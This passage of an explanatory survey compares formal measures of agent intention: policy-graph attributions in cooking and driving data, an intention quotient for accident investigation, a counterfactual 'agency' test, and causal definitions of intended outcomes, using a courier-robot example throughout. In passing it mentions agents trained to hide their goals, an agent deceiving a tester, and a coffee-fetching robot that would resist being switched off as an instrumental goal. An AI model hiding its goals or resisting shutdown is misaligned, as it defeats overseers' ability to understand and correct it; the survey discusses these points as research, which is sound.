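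In their 2024 experiments, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the agent that moved at random also had intentions occasionally, and that it fulfilled them quite reliably. This happened because it had wandered into states from which random moves would usually lead to, say, an onion in the pot. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states in Simple, so they barely affect the metrics. Still, an agent that ignores its surroundings can't be committed to cooking, so a high intention value in a single state does not show that an agent has that commitment.

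### Human drivers

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 driving scenes, each about twenty seconds long, from the public nuScenes dataset. The paper presents the method as a way to explain autonomous vehicles, though HPAI notes that the drivers in the data were human. It describes each moment using eleven features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. Its list of desires includes safe ones, such as keeping in lane or braking for pedestrians at a crossing, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

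With a threshold of 0.5, at least one intention could be attributed 75.7% of the time, and the expected intention was 92.0%. Keeping in lane was the only desire that could be attributed often. Unsafe desires as a group could be attributed 6.2% of the time, with an expected intention of 85.9%.

The results for stop signs partly reflect how the researchers defined the desires. The desires to stop at a sign and to ignore it cover practically the same states and differ only in the action. Braking or stopping fulfils the first, and any other action fulfils the second. A driver in one of these states must do one or the other, so the two intention values add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must reach 0.5. An observer using these desires will therefore always conclude that a driver near a stop sign intends either to stop or to ignore it, and may attribute an intention to ignore the sign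 to a driver who hasn't seen it.

### Which desires the observer lists

A desire that is missing from the list can leave behaviour without a sensible explanation. In one of the driving scenes, another car cut in and the driver braked hard. The method's best explanation was that braking had a 0.2 chance of raising the intention to change lane to the left by 0.008. Montese and colleagues suggest that the braking served a desire they had not listed, such as avoiding an obstacle. At the same moment, the method attributed an intention to change lane to the right, with a value of 0.589, although the driver was already changing to the left and later completed the change.

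An observer can at least notice such gaps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend looking for long stretches with no attributed intention and for intentions that stay high without being fulfilled, then revising the desires or the state descriptions.

A desire that should not be on the list is harder to notice. Suppose the observer of the courier robot hypothesises that the robot wants to scratch the floor. The corresponding state is being in the corridor, and the action is driving on, which is certain to cause a scratch. The robot always does this, so the intention value at the depot is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for delivery. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes matters worse, because the observer would then say that the robot leaving the depot intends to scratch the floor but not to deliver the parcel.

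The mistake doesn't show up in the metrics. The expected intention for the scratch is 1, the maximum, because a desire scores highly if it predicts what the robot does, whether or not the robot acts to fulfil it. Whether a high probability can make a side effect intended is a problem for any measure of this type. With these four states, the definition also can't distinguish wanting to scratch the floor from wanting to drive along the corridor, since both consist of the same state and action. Anscombe would have asked under which of these two descriptions the robot acts intentionally.

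Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions and that attributing intentions to them may not be strictly correct. But they reply that people will do it anyway, often after seeing an agent act only a few times. The method at least makes people state their hypothesis exactly and test it against many observations. They think an attribution should be judged by whether it is useful, reliable and easy to understand. They leave the list of desires to people because a program searching for desires by itself could pick up meaningless correlations, and someone would then have to work out why an agent would want such things.

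This is a good defence if the observer wants to know what the agent will do next. A person standing in the corridor benefits from a reliable prediction that the robot is about to come through and scratch the floor. The defence is weaker if the observer wants to know whether the robot was trying to damage the floor, because the hypothesis that it was gets the highest possible score on the test.

### Agents that are stuck

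The method also has trouble with agents that can't do anything for the moment. In Random 0, the agent trained to work with the human imitation spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, and the observer could attribute no intention to it while it waited. In a run from the 2024 experiments by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, both pots were full of soup for about 80 steps, but the agent had no dish to serve it in because its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. Someone watching might well say that the agent was waiting to serve the soup. Likewise, a belief-desire-intention robot could keep a delivery on its stack while it waited for someone to unlock a door.

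Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues hold that behaviour cannot be intentional when nothing in the surroundings makes the desire achievable. The gap was also useful to them because it led them to examine those 80 steps and find out what the partner was doing. But a low value alone does not show whether the agent has stopped trying or has no way to succeed.

According to Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, the cause is that the intention value combines what the agent chooses with what its surroundings allow. Montese proposes comparing the value with a *potential intention*, the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. If the courier robot took the lift, its intention value for delivery would be 0.6 and its potential intention 0.9, because it could have used the corridor. If it were locked in the depot, both would be close to zero. The comparison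 resembles Cano Córdoba's intention quotient, which places an agent's policy on a scale from the worst available policy to the best.

To make such a comparison, the observer needs to know about actions the agent could have taken but didn't. Someone who has only seen the courier robot use the corridor has no arrows in the graph for the lift, and would have to find out how often the lift works, either by getting the robot to try it or in some other way.

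## Intention as closeness to the best policy across counterfactual scenarios

In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues built a method for investigating accidents that compares what an agent does with what it could have done. The investigator has the agent's policy, the sequence of states that ended in the harm, and a Markov decision process that describes the agent's surroundings, but does not know the agent's goals.

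### What raw probability leaves out

An agent's chance of reaching an event depends on its surroundings as well as its choices. While the pedestrian is still on the kerb, the car at the crossing can have at most a 0.2 chance of a collision, which it gets by holding its speed throughout. A car built to hit people would drive this way, yet its intention value for a collision, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define it, would be only 0.2, below their threshold of 0.5. If a second car were sliding on ice and had a 0.9 chance of hitting someone whatever it did, its intention value would be 0.9.

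Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore place the agent's probability between two extremes. For each state *s*, a model checker calculates P_π(*s*), the probability of the event under the agent's own policy. It also calculates P_max(*s*) and P_min(*s*), the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy could produce. The *scope of agency* is the gap between the extremes:

σ(*s*) = P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)

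The *intention quotient* measures how far up that gap the agent's policy lies:

ρ(*s*) = (P_π(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*))

For the car at the kerb, the scope is 0.2. Braking at once has a quotient of 0, holding and then braking has 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and holding throughout has 1. For the car on the ice, the scope is 0, so the quotient is undefined.

The quotient depends heavily on which policies count as available. Investigators may exclude policies from the reference set that no reasonable driver would use, such as stopping when nobody is near. Suppose they also decide that a car need not stop for someone who is merely standing on the kerb, and so exclude immediate braking. The lowest probability then rises from 0 to 0.1, and the quotient for holding and then braking falls from 0.5 to 0. The car now looks as careful as possible, although it has driven in the same way.

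### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues begin with a stricter definition, for an agent that knows everything about its surroundings. Such an agent shows evidence of intending an event only if its policy makes the event as likely as possible. They compare this definition to an earlier attempt to connect decision processes with BDI agents.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, showed how to translate between MDP policies and BDI intentions. To get an intention from a policy, one follows the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until the value of the states stops rising. The state at that point becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan. To get a policy from plans, one assigns each state the action that a plan specifies there, and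 assigns no action to states that no plan passes through. The resulting policy is complete but not very good. They argue that if a BDI agent always picks the intention and plan with the highest expected utility, its plans will agree with the best policy. Simari and Parsons (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, also compared the two designs on Tileworld. The MDP consistently did better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly.

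If the courier robot takes the corridor, the most likely result is a state in which the parcel has arrived and the floor has a scratch. The translation treats that whole state as the intention, so it does not separate the delivery from the scratch.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues object that the correspondence holds only for optimal policies. Simari and Parsons's search will run on any policy, but their proofs assume an optimal one. Real agents seldom have the best policy for any single goal. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis gives three reasons why an agent that intends an event might not have the best policy for it. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing the event against other goals, or it may have learned in a model that differs slightly from the investigator's. The quotient allows for such agents by measuring how close their policies are to the best one for the event.

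### From single states to a verdict

An accident usually involves a series of decisions, and some matter more than others. For a sequence of states τ, the scope of agency is the plain average of the scopes, while the quotient is an average weighted by scope:

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(*s*) · ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*), summed over the states *s* in τ.

Since σ(*s*) · ρ(*s*) equals P_π(*s*) − P_min(*s*), this is the agent's total margin above the minimum across states, divided by the largest total margin it could have had. States in which the agent had no influence add nothing to either total.

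Suppose the car holds its speed, the pedestrian steps out, and the car brakes but still hits the pedestrian. While the pedestrian is at the kerb, the probability of a collision is 0.1, in a range from 0 to 0.2. Once the pedestrian steps out, it is 0.5, in a range from 0.5 to 1. The quotients are 0.5 and 0, with a plain average of 0.25. The weighted average is lower, at (0.1 + 0) / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.14, because the car has more influence at the second state, where it does everything it can to avoid the collision. The average scope over these two states is 0.35. The sequence also includes the collision, which has a scope of 0, so the average scope falls to 0.23 while the weighted quotient stays the same.

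In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. With that scope, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Anything else is inconclusive. They call these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and think that everyone with a stake in the case should ideally agree on them beforehand. The thresholds could be stricter in cases that require proof beyond reasonable doubt than in civil cases, where the balance of the evidence is often enough.

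### Generating counterfactual scenarios

When the original sequence is inconclusive, the investigator looks at counterfactual scenarios, which are variants of what happened. The agent's policy specifies what it would do in every state of the model, so the investigator can calculate its quotient in situations it never met. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe three ways to find such scenarios:

- An expert asks questions such as "What if the car had driven slower?" or "What if the pedestrian had been visible earlier?" and translates each into a sequence of states. This takes the most human work.
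- A program varies selected features of the original situation within ranges that someone has judged sensible.
- A program collects sequences whose states all lie within a set distance of the original ones. If the model has no obvious measure of distance, the program can treat two states as close when actions have similar results in both. Such distances are expensive to compute, and it is harder to explain to a user why two states count as close.

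In both automatic methods, every scenario must be possible in the model and must end in the event, but the agent under investigation need not be one that would have produced it. A cautious driver might never get into most of the situations that lead to a collision, but the investigator can still ask what the driver would do in each one.

The thesis corrects the description of the second method. In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues called the features to vary "integral" and gave the car's speed and position as examples. Their formula sets each varied feature to one value for the whole sequence, which makes sense for the slipperiness of a road but not for the position of a moving car. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba swaps the labels. The integral features are now those that make up the course of events, and they stay as they were, while the program varies "peripheral" features of the surroundings,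 as it had already done in the experiment.

### The car and the pedestrian

In that experiment, a car drives down a street with a crosswalk. A parked truck hides a pedestrian who is about to cross, and part of the road is slippery. The car hits the pedestrian. At each step, the car can brake, accelerate or coast, with uncertain effects on its speed, and the pedestrian can move one metre in any direction or stand still. The pedestrian prefers the crosswalk and tries to avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states, and the reference set leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

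Along the original sequence, the car's quotient was 0.73, meaning it was driving in nearly the way most likely to cause a collision. But the scope was only 0.18, too low for a verdict on intention. A different driver on the same road, with the same view, would have had a similar chance of hitting the pedestrian.

The researchers then generated scenarios five at a time. They varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck was there. These are the averages over five runs, with the original sequence included in each count:

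| Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The quotient passed 0.75 with the first batch, but the scope did not reach 0.50 until the fourth. At that point the method classifies the behaviour as intentional. The calculation took a little over five minutes.

The scenarios that raise the scope most have a drier road, no truck, and a pedestrian who pays less attention to the car. The verdict therefore depends largely on what the car would have done in easier conditions than those of the accident. That is reasonable for judging what the car intended, because its behaviour in easy conditions is harder to attribute to the circumstances. But the verdict doesn't show that the car could have prevented this collision, and the original scope of 0.18 suggests that it mostly couldn't.

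Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran the same test on two other drivers. Cano Córdoba later explained that, of the three, the first heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can, the second ignores the pedestrian's position, and the third is cautious.

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
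| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

On the original sequence, the three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart, but a single scenario with a large scope separated them. The results match how the researchers designed the drivers. Cano Córdoba treats this as an illustration of the method and says that a proper validation would compare the quotient with people's judgements of what the drivers intended.

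For the second driver, the program stopped at its limit of 100 scenarios with the quotient apparently settling at about 0.53, so more scenarios would probably not have helped. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling quotients can represent negligence or recklessness. A driver who wants to hit the pedestrian will wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one drives the same way regardless, and so ends up somewhere between the best and worst policies. But the same range of values is supposed to mean that the evidence is insufficient, which is a different finding from recklessness. A badly trained attacker could also score 0.53.

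Low quotients have a similar problem. Cano Córdoba proves that if one asks about avoiding an event instead of reaching it, the scope stays the same and the quotient becomes 1 minus its old value. The cautious driver's quotient of 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian therefore becomes 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian, which seems right for this driver. But an agent can avoid something without having considered it. A courier robot that had no information about floors and took the lift only because the lift was nearer would still have a quotient of 1 for avoiding scratches.

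### The courier robot and the mat

No other option gives the courier robot a better chance of delivery than the corridor, so its quotient for delivery is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, with a scope of 0.9. No other option makes a scratch more likely either, so the quotient for the scratch is also 1, with a scope of 1. Comparing the robot's policy with other policies therefore does not distinguish its goal from the side effect.

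The result can get worse with a different reference set. Suppose the investigators leave out waiting because a courier has to attempt its deliveries. The lowest chance of delivery is now the lift's 0.6, so the scope for delivery shrinks to 0.3, which is too small for a verdict. The scope for the scratch is still 1. The investigators would find evidence that the robot intended to scratch the floor, but not enough that it intended to deliver the parcel.

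A counterfactual scenario is more informative. Suppose a mat runs the length of the corridor and covers half its width. Driving on the mat delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and leaves no scratch, so its expected utility is 9. Driving on the bare half still has an expected utility of 8, so the robot uses the mat. Its quotient for delivery remains 1, but its quotient for the scratch is now 0, because it could have scratched the floor and did not. The scope for the scratch is 1 in both scenarios, so they have equal weight and the average quotient for the scratch is 0.5, which is inconclusive.

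The average of 0.5 is an improvement on 1, but the most useful evidence is the 0 in the second scenario. A robot that wanted to damage the floor would have driven on the bare half and scored 1 both times, so the 0 is much stronger evidence against that hypothesis than the average is.

The average also depends on which scenarios the investigators include. With three scenarios with a mat and one without, the average would be 0.25, low enough to count as evidence that the robot did not intend the scratch. If they varied only the lighting in the corridor, it would stay at 1 however many scenarios they added. Someone has to think of a change that would make the robot behave differently if it were trying to cause the scratch, and a program that samples features at random may not find one.

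### Telling the agent that its best action will fail

Another test uses counterfactuals chosen to fit the goal in question. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed it as the "intentional agency experiment" in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019), the post was one of 28 that came out of a writing day at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in July 2018.

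The test starts from a causal model of the world, a hypothesised goal G, and an agent with several possible actions. The best action for G is the one with the highest P(G | do(*a*)), the probability of G if an intervention sets the agent's action to *a*.

1. The tester asks the agent to choose an action. If it does not choose the best one for G, the test ends, and the agent does not have that goal.
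2. If it does, the tester tells it that G will not happen if it takes that action, and lets it choose again.
3. If it switches to the next best action for G, the tester says that this one will fail too, and so on.

The agent's agency with respect to G increases with the number of rounds it passes. Gietelink Oldenziel describes intention as "a certain constellation of counterfactuals" and denies that it is a number or a yes-or-no property.

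To apply this test to the courier robot, we need a second way of scratching the floor. Suppose there is also a back passage, where the robot would deliver the parcel half the time and certainly scratch the floor. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the tester says that the corridor will not get the parcel delivered, the robot takes the lift, and if the lift will not work either, it takes the back passage, so it passes the test for delivery. In the test for the scratch, the robot again chooses the corridor first, which is as good a way to scratch the floor as any. But if the tester says that the corridor will not lead to a scratch, the corridor's expected utility is now 9, so the robot stays there and fails the test at the second round.

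An agent that cares about more than one thing can fail the test for a goal it is pursuing. If the courier robot valued a scratch at −5, the corridor would be worth only 4 and the robot would choose the lift, worth 6. It would fail the test for delivery on its first choice, even though it was carrying a parcel to the recipient. Gietelink Oldenziel would relax the rule to accept actions that are nearly the best, and give agents with limited computing power time to think. The test is also unreliable if the agent knows about it and tries to deceive the tester.

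A commenter, Vaniver, raised a more basic objection. A rock released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, as if it wanted to be there. The test uses only the actions an object takes, not those it could have taken, so Vaniver didn't see how it would distinguish a rock that could float but decides to roll from a rock that can only roll. We normally conclude that a rock can only roll by examining it and finding nothing that could make it float.

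Gietelink Oldenziel replied that talk of actions makes sense only within a simplified model of the world that includes actions and counterfactuals. A rock has neither in such a model, and nobody can ask a rock or an ant to consider a hypothetical situation. Putting an obstacle between an ant and some sugar to see whether it finds a way round only approximates the test. In the pure version, the agent has to imagine that it takes the action and that an omnipotent being prevents the goal at the last moment, with nothing else changed. Only a human or a sophisticated robot could do that, and even they would tend to assume other changes. The courier robot, for example, might infer that the corridor was blocked.

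Vaniver was not fully satisfied, because an ant at least has senses and one can ask how it would behave if it sensed something different. On Gietelink Oldenziel's view, a thermostat would have no actions because it considers no hypotheticals, even though, unlike a rock, it reacts to its surroundings.

The intention quotient handles the rock more simply. A rock in a bowl has only one policy, so its highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the bottom are the same and the scope is 0. An ant that could walk away from the sugar has some scope, whether or not it can imagine anything. But this depends on the modeler listing the right actions. If the modeler mistakenly gave the rock the option of floating, it would score 1 for reaching the bottom, with a scope of 1.

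### What the investigator has to know

To use the method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, an investigator therefore needs a correct model of everything relevant to the case. Such models are often unavailable, though they hope that realistic simulators will help. The investigator also needs the agent's policy in a form that fits the model. If the agent is a neural network, this means working out what it would do in each relevant state, perhaps by sampling its decisions. The investigator could instead try to reconstruct a policy or a reward from recorded behaviour, but Cano Córdoba warns that researchers have trained agents to hide their goals, which could make such a reconstruction wrong.

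Only the car makes choices in this model. Everyone else, including the pedestrian, is part of the environment and behaves according to probabilities. This is adequate for judging one car if the probabilities are right, but it leaves out intentions that several agents share.

The account also leaves out the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. The car accelerates to 80 in low-speed areas, which counts as evidence of intentional speeding under this account, although the car is only trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that the fault is systematic and affects other road users in the same way as deliberate speeding. That may justify holding the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't make the speeding intentional. A scenario with a 50 km/h sign, which the camera reads correctly, would help to reveal the error, but the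 investigator would have to think of trying it.

The same gap affects a definition of commitment Cano Córdoba adds in the thesis. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. The idea comes from Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, but this definition uses the model's probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs. If the courier robot wrongly believed that both routes were closed and gave up, Cohen and Levesque would say it had been committed all along, while its quotient for delivery would drop to 0.

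For these reasons, Cano Córdoba claims only to measure evidence of intentional behaviour. An agent that intended the event would have a high quotient, but an agent that chose its actions at random could also have a high quotient by chance.

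## Intention as the outcome that explains a choice

The intention quotient leaves out what the agent believes and what it values. If we know both, we can ask which outcomes led the agent to choose one action over another. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she acts with the intention of making them grow. Suppose watering also gets her shoes wet. If her shoes were certain to get wet anyway, she would still want to water the plants, so the wet shoes are a side effect.

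### Trolleys and levers

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar idea to model how people judge each other's intentions. It describes a choice with an influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and sources of utility, and arrows showing which nodes depend on which. From the diagram, one can work out the agent's best policy and the best outcome it can foresee from that policy. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, with their values in that outcome, whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy.

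In the standard trolley problem, a bystander who pulls the lever foresees that five people will live and one man will die. Pulling the lever is still the best policy if we remove the nodes for the man, but not if we remove the nodes for the five, because pulling it would then only kill the man. So the bystander intends to save the five but does not intend the man's death.

In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five survive only if the trolley hits the man and stops. The bystander now intends the trolley to hit the man, but still does not intend his death. People judge pulling the lever less acceptable in this variant. The number of deaths is the same, so the difference in intention may explain why.

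The model also covers plans with several steps. In a case from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, one lever diverts a trolley from the main track, where there is one person, to a side track, where there are five. A second lever can then divert it from the side track onto an empty one. The best policy is to pull both levers, so the model predicts that someone who pulls the first one intends to save all six people.

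Because an observer often doesn't know what the agent wants, the model starts with probabilities for different desires, such as wanting particular people dead or valuing a brother above strangers, and updates them when the agent acts. To test the model, the researchers showed 100 people 11 versions of the standard layout, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. The agent, Hank, always pulled the lever in the versions they reported. Participants said whether pulling it was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track.

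In every version, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than to kill. They said he intended to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or at 0.95 when the model had three adjustable parameters instead of five.

This is a very good fit, but all 11 versions had the same layout and differed only in who stood where. The results therefore mainly support the model's account of how people infer desires. They provide less evidence about the removal test, which matters most when the layout changes. The researchers relied on published findings for the loop and had not yet tested the case with two levers.

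### Guaranteeing an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapted the idea to causal models in 2018. They guarantee an outcome instead of removing it, by fixing it at the value the agent's actual choice would give it. They then check whether some other action would be at least as good for the agent. All the calculations use the agent's own utilities and probabilities.

Let O be one or more outcome variables. An agent *intends to affect* O by doing *a* if there is a set O′ that includes O and meets two conditions:

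1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O′ fixed as under *a*) for at least one alternative *a′* in the reference set.
2. No smaller set taken from O′ meets condition 1.

The set O′ contains what the agent is trying to affect. Once all of it is guaranteed, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*.

A murder plot shows why both conditions are needed. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death and −200 to jail. If he puts the chance of jail at one in ten, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80, and not planting it has an expected utility of 0.

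If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would still be worth 0. If both deaths were guaranteed, not planting it would be worth 100, so the pair of deaths meets condition 1. The pair fails condition 2 because guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough by itself. Without condition 2, any side effect would count as intended when grouped with a real goal.

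Now suppose that Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If one death were guaranteed, not planting it would be worth only 50, so a test that considered one outcome at a time would imply that he intends neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, not planting it would be worth 100. The pair meets both conditions, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies.

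This still does not specify which value of a variable the agent intends. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but the patient may die. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value is a possible result of its action, and expects no more utility from any other possible value. The surgeon therefore intends the patient to survive, even if the operation fails.

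### Delivery and scratch

We need to check only two outcome variables for the courier robot. The table shows what each route would be worth if we fixed one or both variables at the values they take when the robot uses the corridor.

| Fixed as under the corridor | Corridor | Lift | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Delivery | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Scratch | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

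With delivery fixed at the corridor's rate of 0.9, the lift is worth 9, more than the corridor's 8. The robot therefore intends to affect the delivery, and since an arrival is better than a failure, it intends the parcel to arrive. With the scratch fixed, the lift is worth only 5, so the scratch does not explain the choice. Fixing both makes the lift as good as the corridor, but fixing delivery alone is enough. Most people would probably give the same verdicts, which neither the raw probabilities nor the intention quotient produced.

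On this account, the robot either intends an outcome or does not, although its beliefs and utilities are matters of degree. If the robot valued a scratch at 0.01 instead of −1, the corridor would be worth 9.01. Guaranteeing the delivery would raise the other options only to 9, so explaining the choice would require both the delivery and the scratch, and the robot would intend both. The same would be true if it valued a scratch at 5. Other small penalties, such as for the time each route takes, would shift the threshold at which the robot intends the scratch, but the verdict would still be yes or no.

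### Compared with what?

The verdicts about the robot are the same whether we compare the corridor with the lift, with waiting or with both. In other cases, the verdicts can depend on which alternatives we compare. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school and clinic he supports at 1. His first programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, his second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each programme costs 1 to run. The first is therefore worth 8, the second 6 and doing nothing 0.

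Daniel picks the first programme and seems to intend to support both schools and clinics, but whether he counts as intending both depends on the reference set. If the set contains both the second programme and doing nothing, he does not intend to support the clinics. With the 5 schools guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools alone explain his choice. If the set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both. Doing nothing would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed, and he would give up the programme only if both were guaranteed.

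Doing nothing is often a natural alternative to compare a choice with, but this comparison can hide a reason for the choice. For example, the version of the courier robot that values a scratch at −5 uses the lift. Compared with waiting, it takes the lift in order to deliver the parcel, which explains why it set off. Sparing the floor is not a reason in this comparison, because waiting would spare it too. Compared with the corridor, the robot takes the lift in order to spare the floor, since the corridor would be worth 9, against the lift's 6, if the floor were sure to stay unscratched.

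Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set include the default action and sometimes the action society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about what belongs in it.

In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet argues that intentions themselves involve a comparison, and that a person intends to do one thing rather than another. In Peet's main example, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers that a family is inside but reluctantly keeps pumping for the money. Peet thinks that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. If he could keep pumping without killing them, he would.

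This gives some philosophical support to using a reference set, but Peet's view differs from the formal test on side effects. Ben would still lose his payment by stopping if the family were going to die anyway, so under the 2018 definition he does not intend their deaths, even when we compare pumping with stopping. Peet's view would likewise suggest that the original courier robot intends to scratch the floor rather than take the lift.

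### From variables to particular outcomes

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of a guarantee but ask which outcomes the agent intends in which circumstances. Their definition covers policies as well as single actions. It uses *settings*, each of which fixes everything that the model leaves to chance. An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the values of O in setting *e* under these conditions:

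1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings in which we guarantee its value. For every variable in O, that set includes *e*.
2. For some alternative policy in the reference set, the expected utility is at least as high as that of π once each variable in Y has, in its chosen settings, the value that π would give it. In other settings, the variables behave as usual.
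3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, meets condition 2.

Condition 1 allows for agents with several reasons, such as Louis when he wants two people dead. Condition 2 contains the guarantee. Condition 3 excludes side effects, as before, and also settings in which the outcome would have happened anyway.

The main example is a program that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The program can do equally well by matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive videos. Suppose it always shows addictive videos. If the user were certain to watch whatever it showed, any other policy would be just as good, so the program intends the user to watch.

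Now suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which serves the program's goal even better but is outside its influence. Ward and colleagues use this case to show two faults in the 2018 definition of intending to bring about a value. The program intends to affect what the user does, and the best possible value is that the user falls asleep with the app on. The definition therefore implies that the program intends an outcome it cannot influence. It also implies that the program does not intend the user to watch in the ordinary way, although that is the reason for its policy.

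The newer definition corrects both faults. Say that ordinary watching is worth 1, sleeping with the app on is worth 2, and the user falls asleep one time in ten. The addictive policy is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and always showing comedy is worth 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. To close the gap of 0.45, we only need to guarantee that the user watches when awake and in the mood for drama. A comedy fan would have watched anyway, and a sleeping user would have left the app on anyway, so condition 3 leaves them out. (A comparison with always showing drama brings in the comedy fans.)

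The same reasoning applies to the courier robot if chance decides only whether each route works. If the alternative is waiting, the robot intentionally causes the delivery on every trip where the parcel arrives, but if the alternative is taking the lift, it does so only on those where the lift would have failed.

Another difference is that the newer definition needs only one suitable alternative, and condition 3 uses that same alternative throughout. So even if the reference set also includes the second programme, we can compare Daniel's programme with doing nothing and conclude that he intends to support both schools and clinics. This also helps with ties. If the robot had a second corridor, also worth 8, that corridor would be as good as the first under the 2018 definition, even with no outcome guaranteed. The robot would then intend nothing unless someone left the second corridor out of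 the reference set. Under the newer definition, we can still compare the first corridor with the lift.

But a long list of alternatives can produce odd intentions under either definition. Suppose the robot could also deliver the parcel for certain by crashing through a glass door, with a penalty of 50. If the glass were sure to stay intact, this route would be worth 10, which is better than the corridor. With the crash in the reference set, the robot intends to keep the glass intact every time it takes the corridor, though few people would give that as its reason.

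### Causes and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In the simplest case, an actual cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The full definition also covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken either way, but if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, it would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

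The definition also implies that agents cannot intentionally cause anything they believe they cannot influence. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, describes a similar constraint, that people can intend only what they believe they control.

Two further theorems concern instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step. In a causal diagram, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Conversely, any diagram with such a path can be given equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome.

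The same condition applies to what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive for a variable if its utility would change were it able to control that variable separately from the other effects of its decision. Ward and colleagues conclude from this match that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals.

The courier robot has an incentive to control the scratch but does not intend it. In the diagram, an arrow leads from its choice of route to the scratch, and another from the scratch to its utility. It has the incentive because it would gain 1 if it could take the corridor and leave the floor as the lift would have left it. The diagram alone can rule out an intention, but we also need the probabilities and utilities to establish one.

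### Choosing the variables

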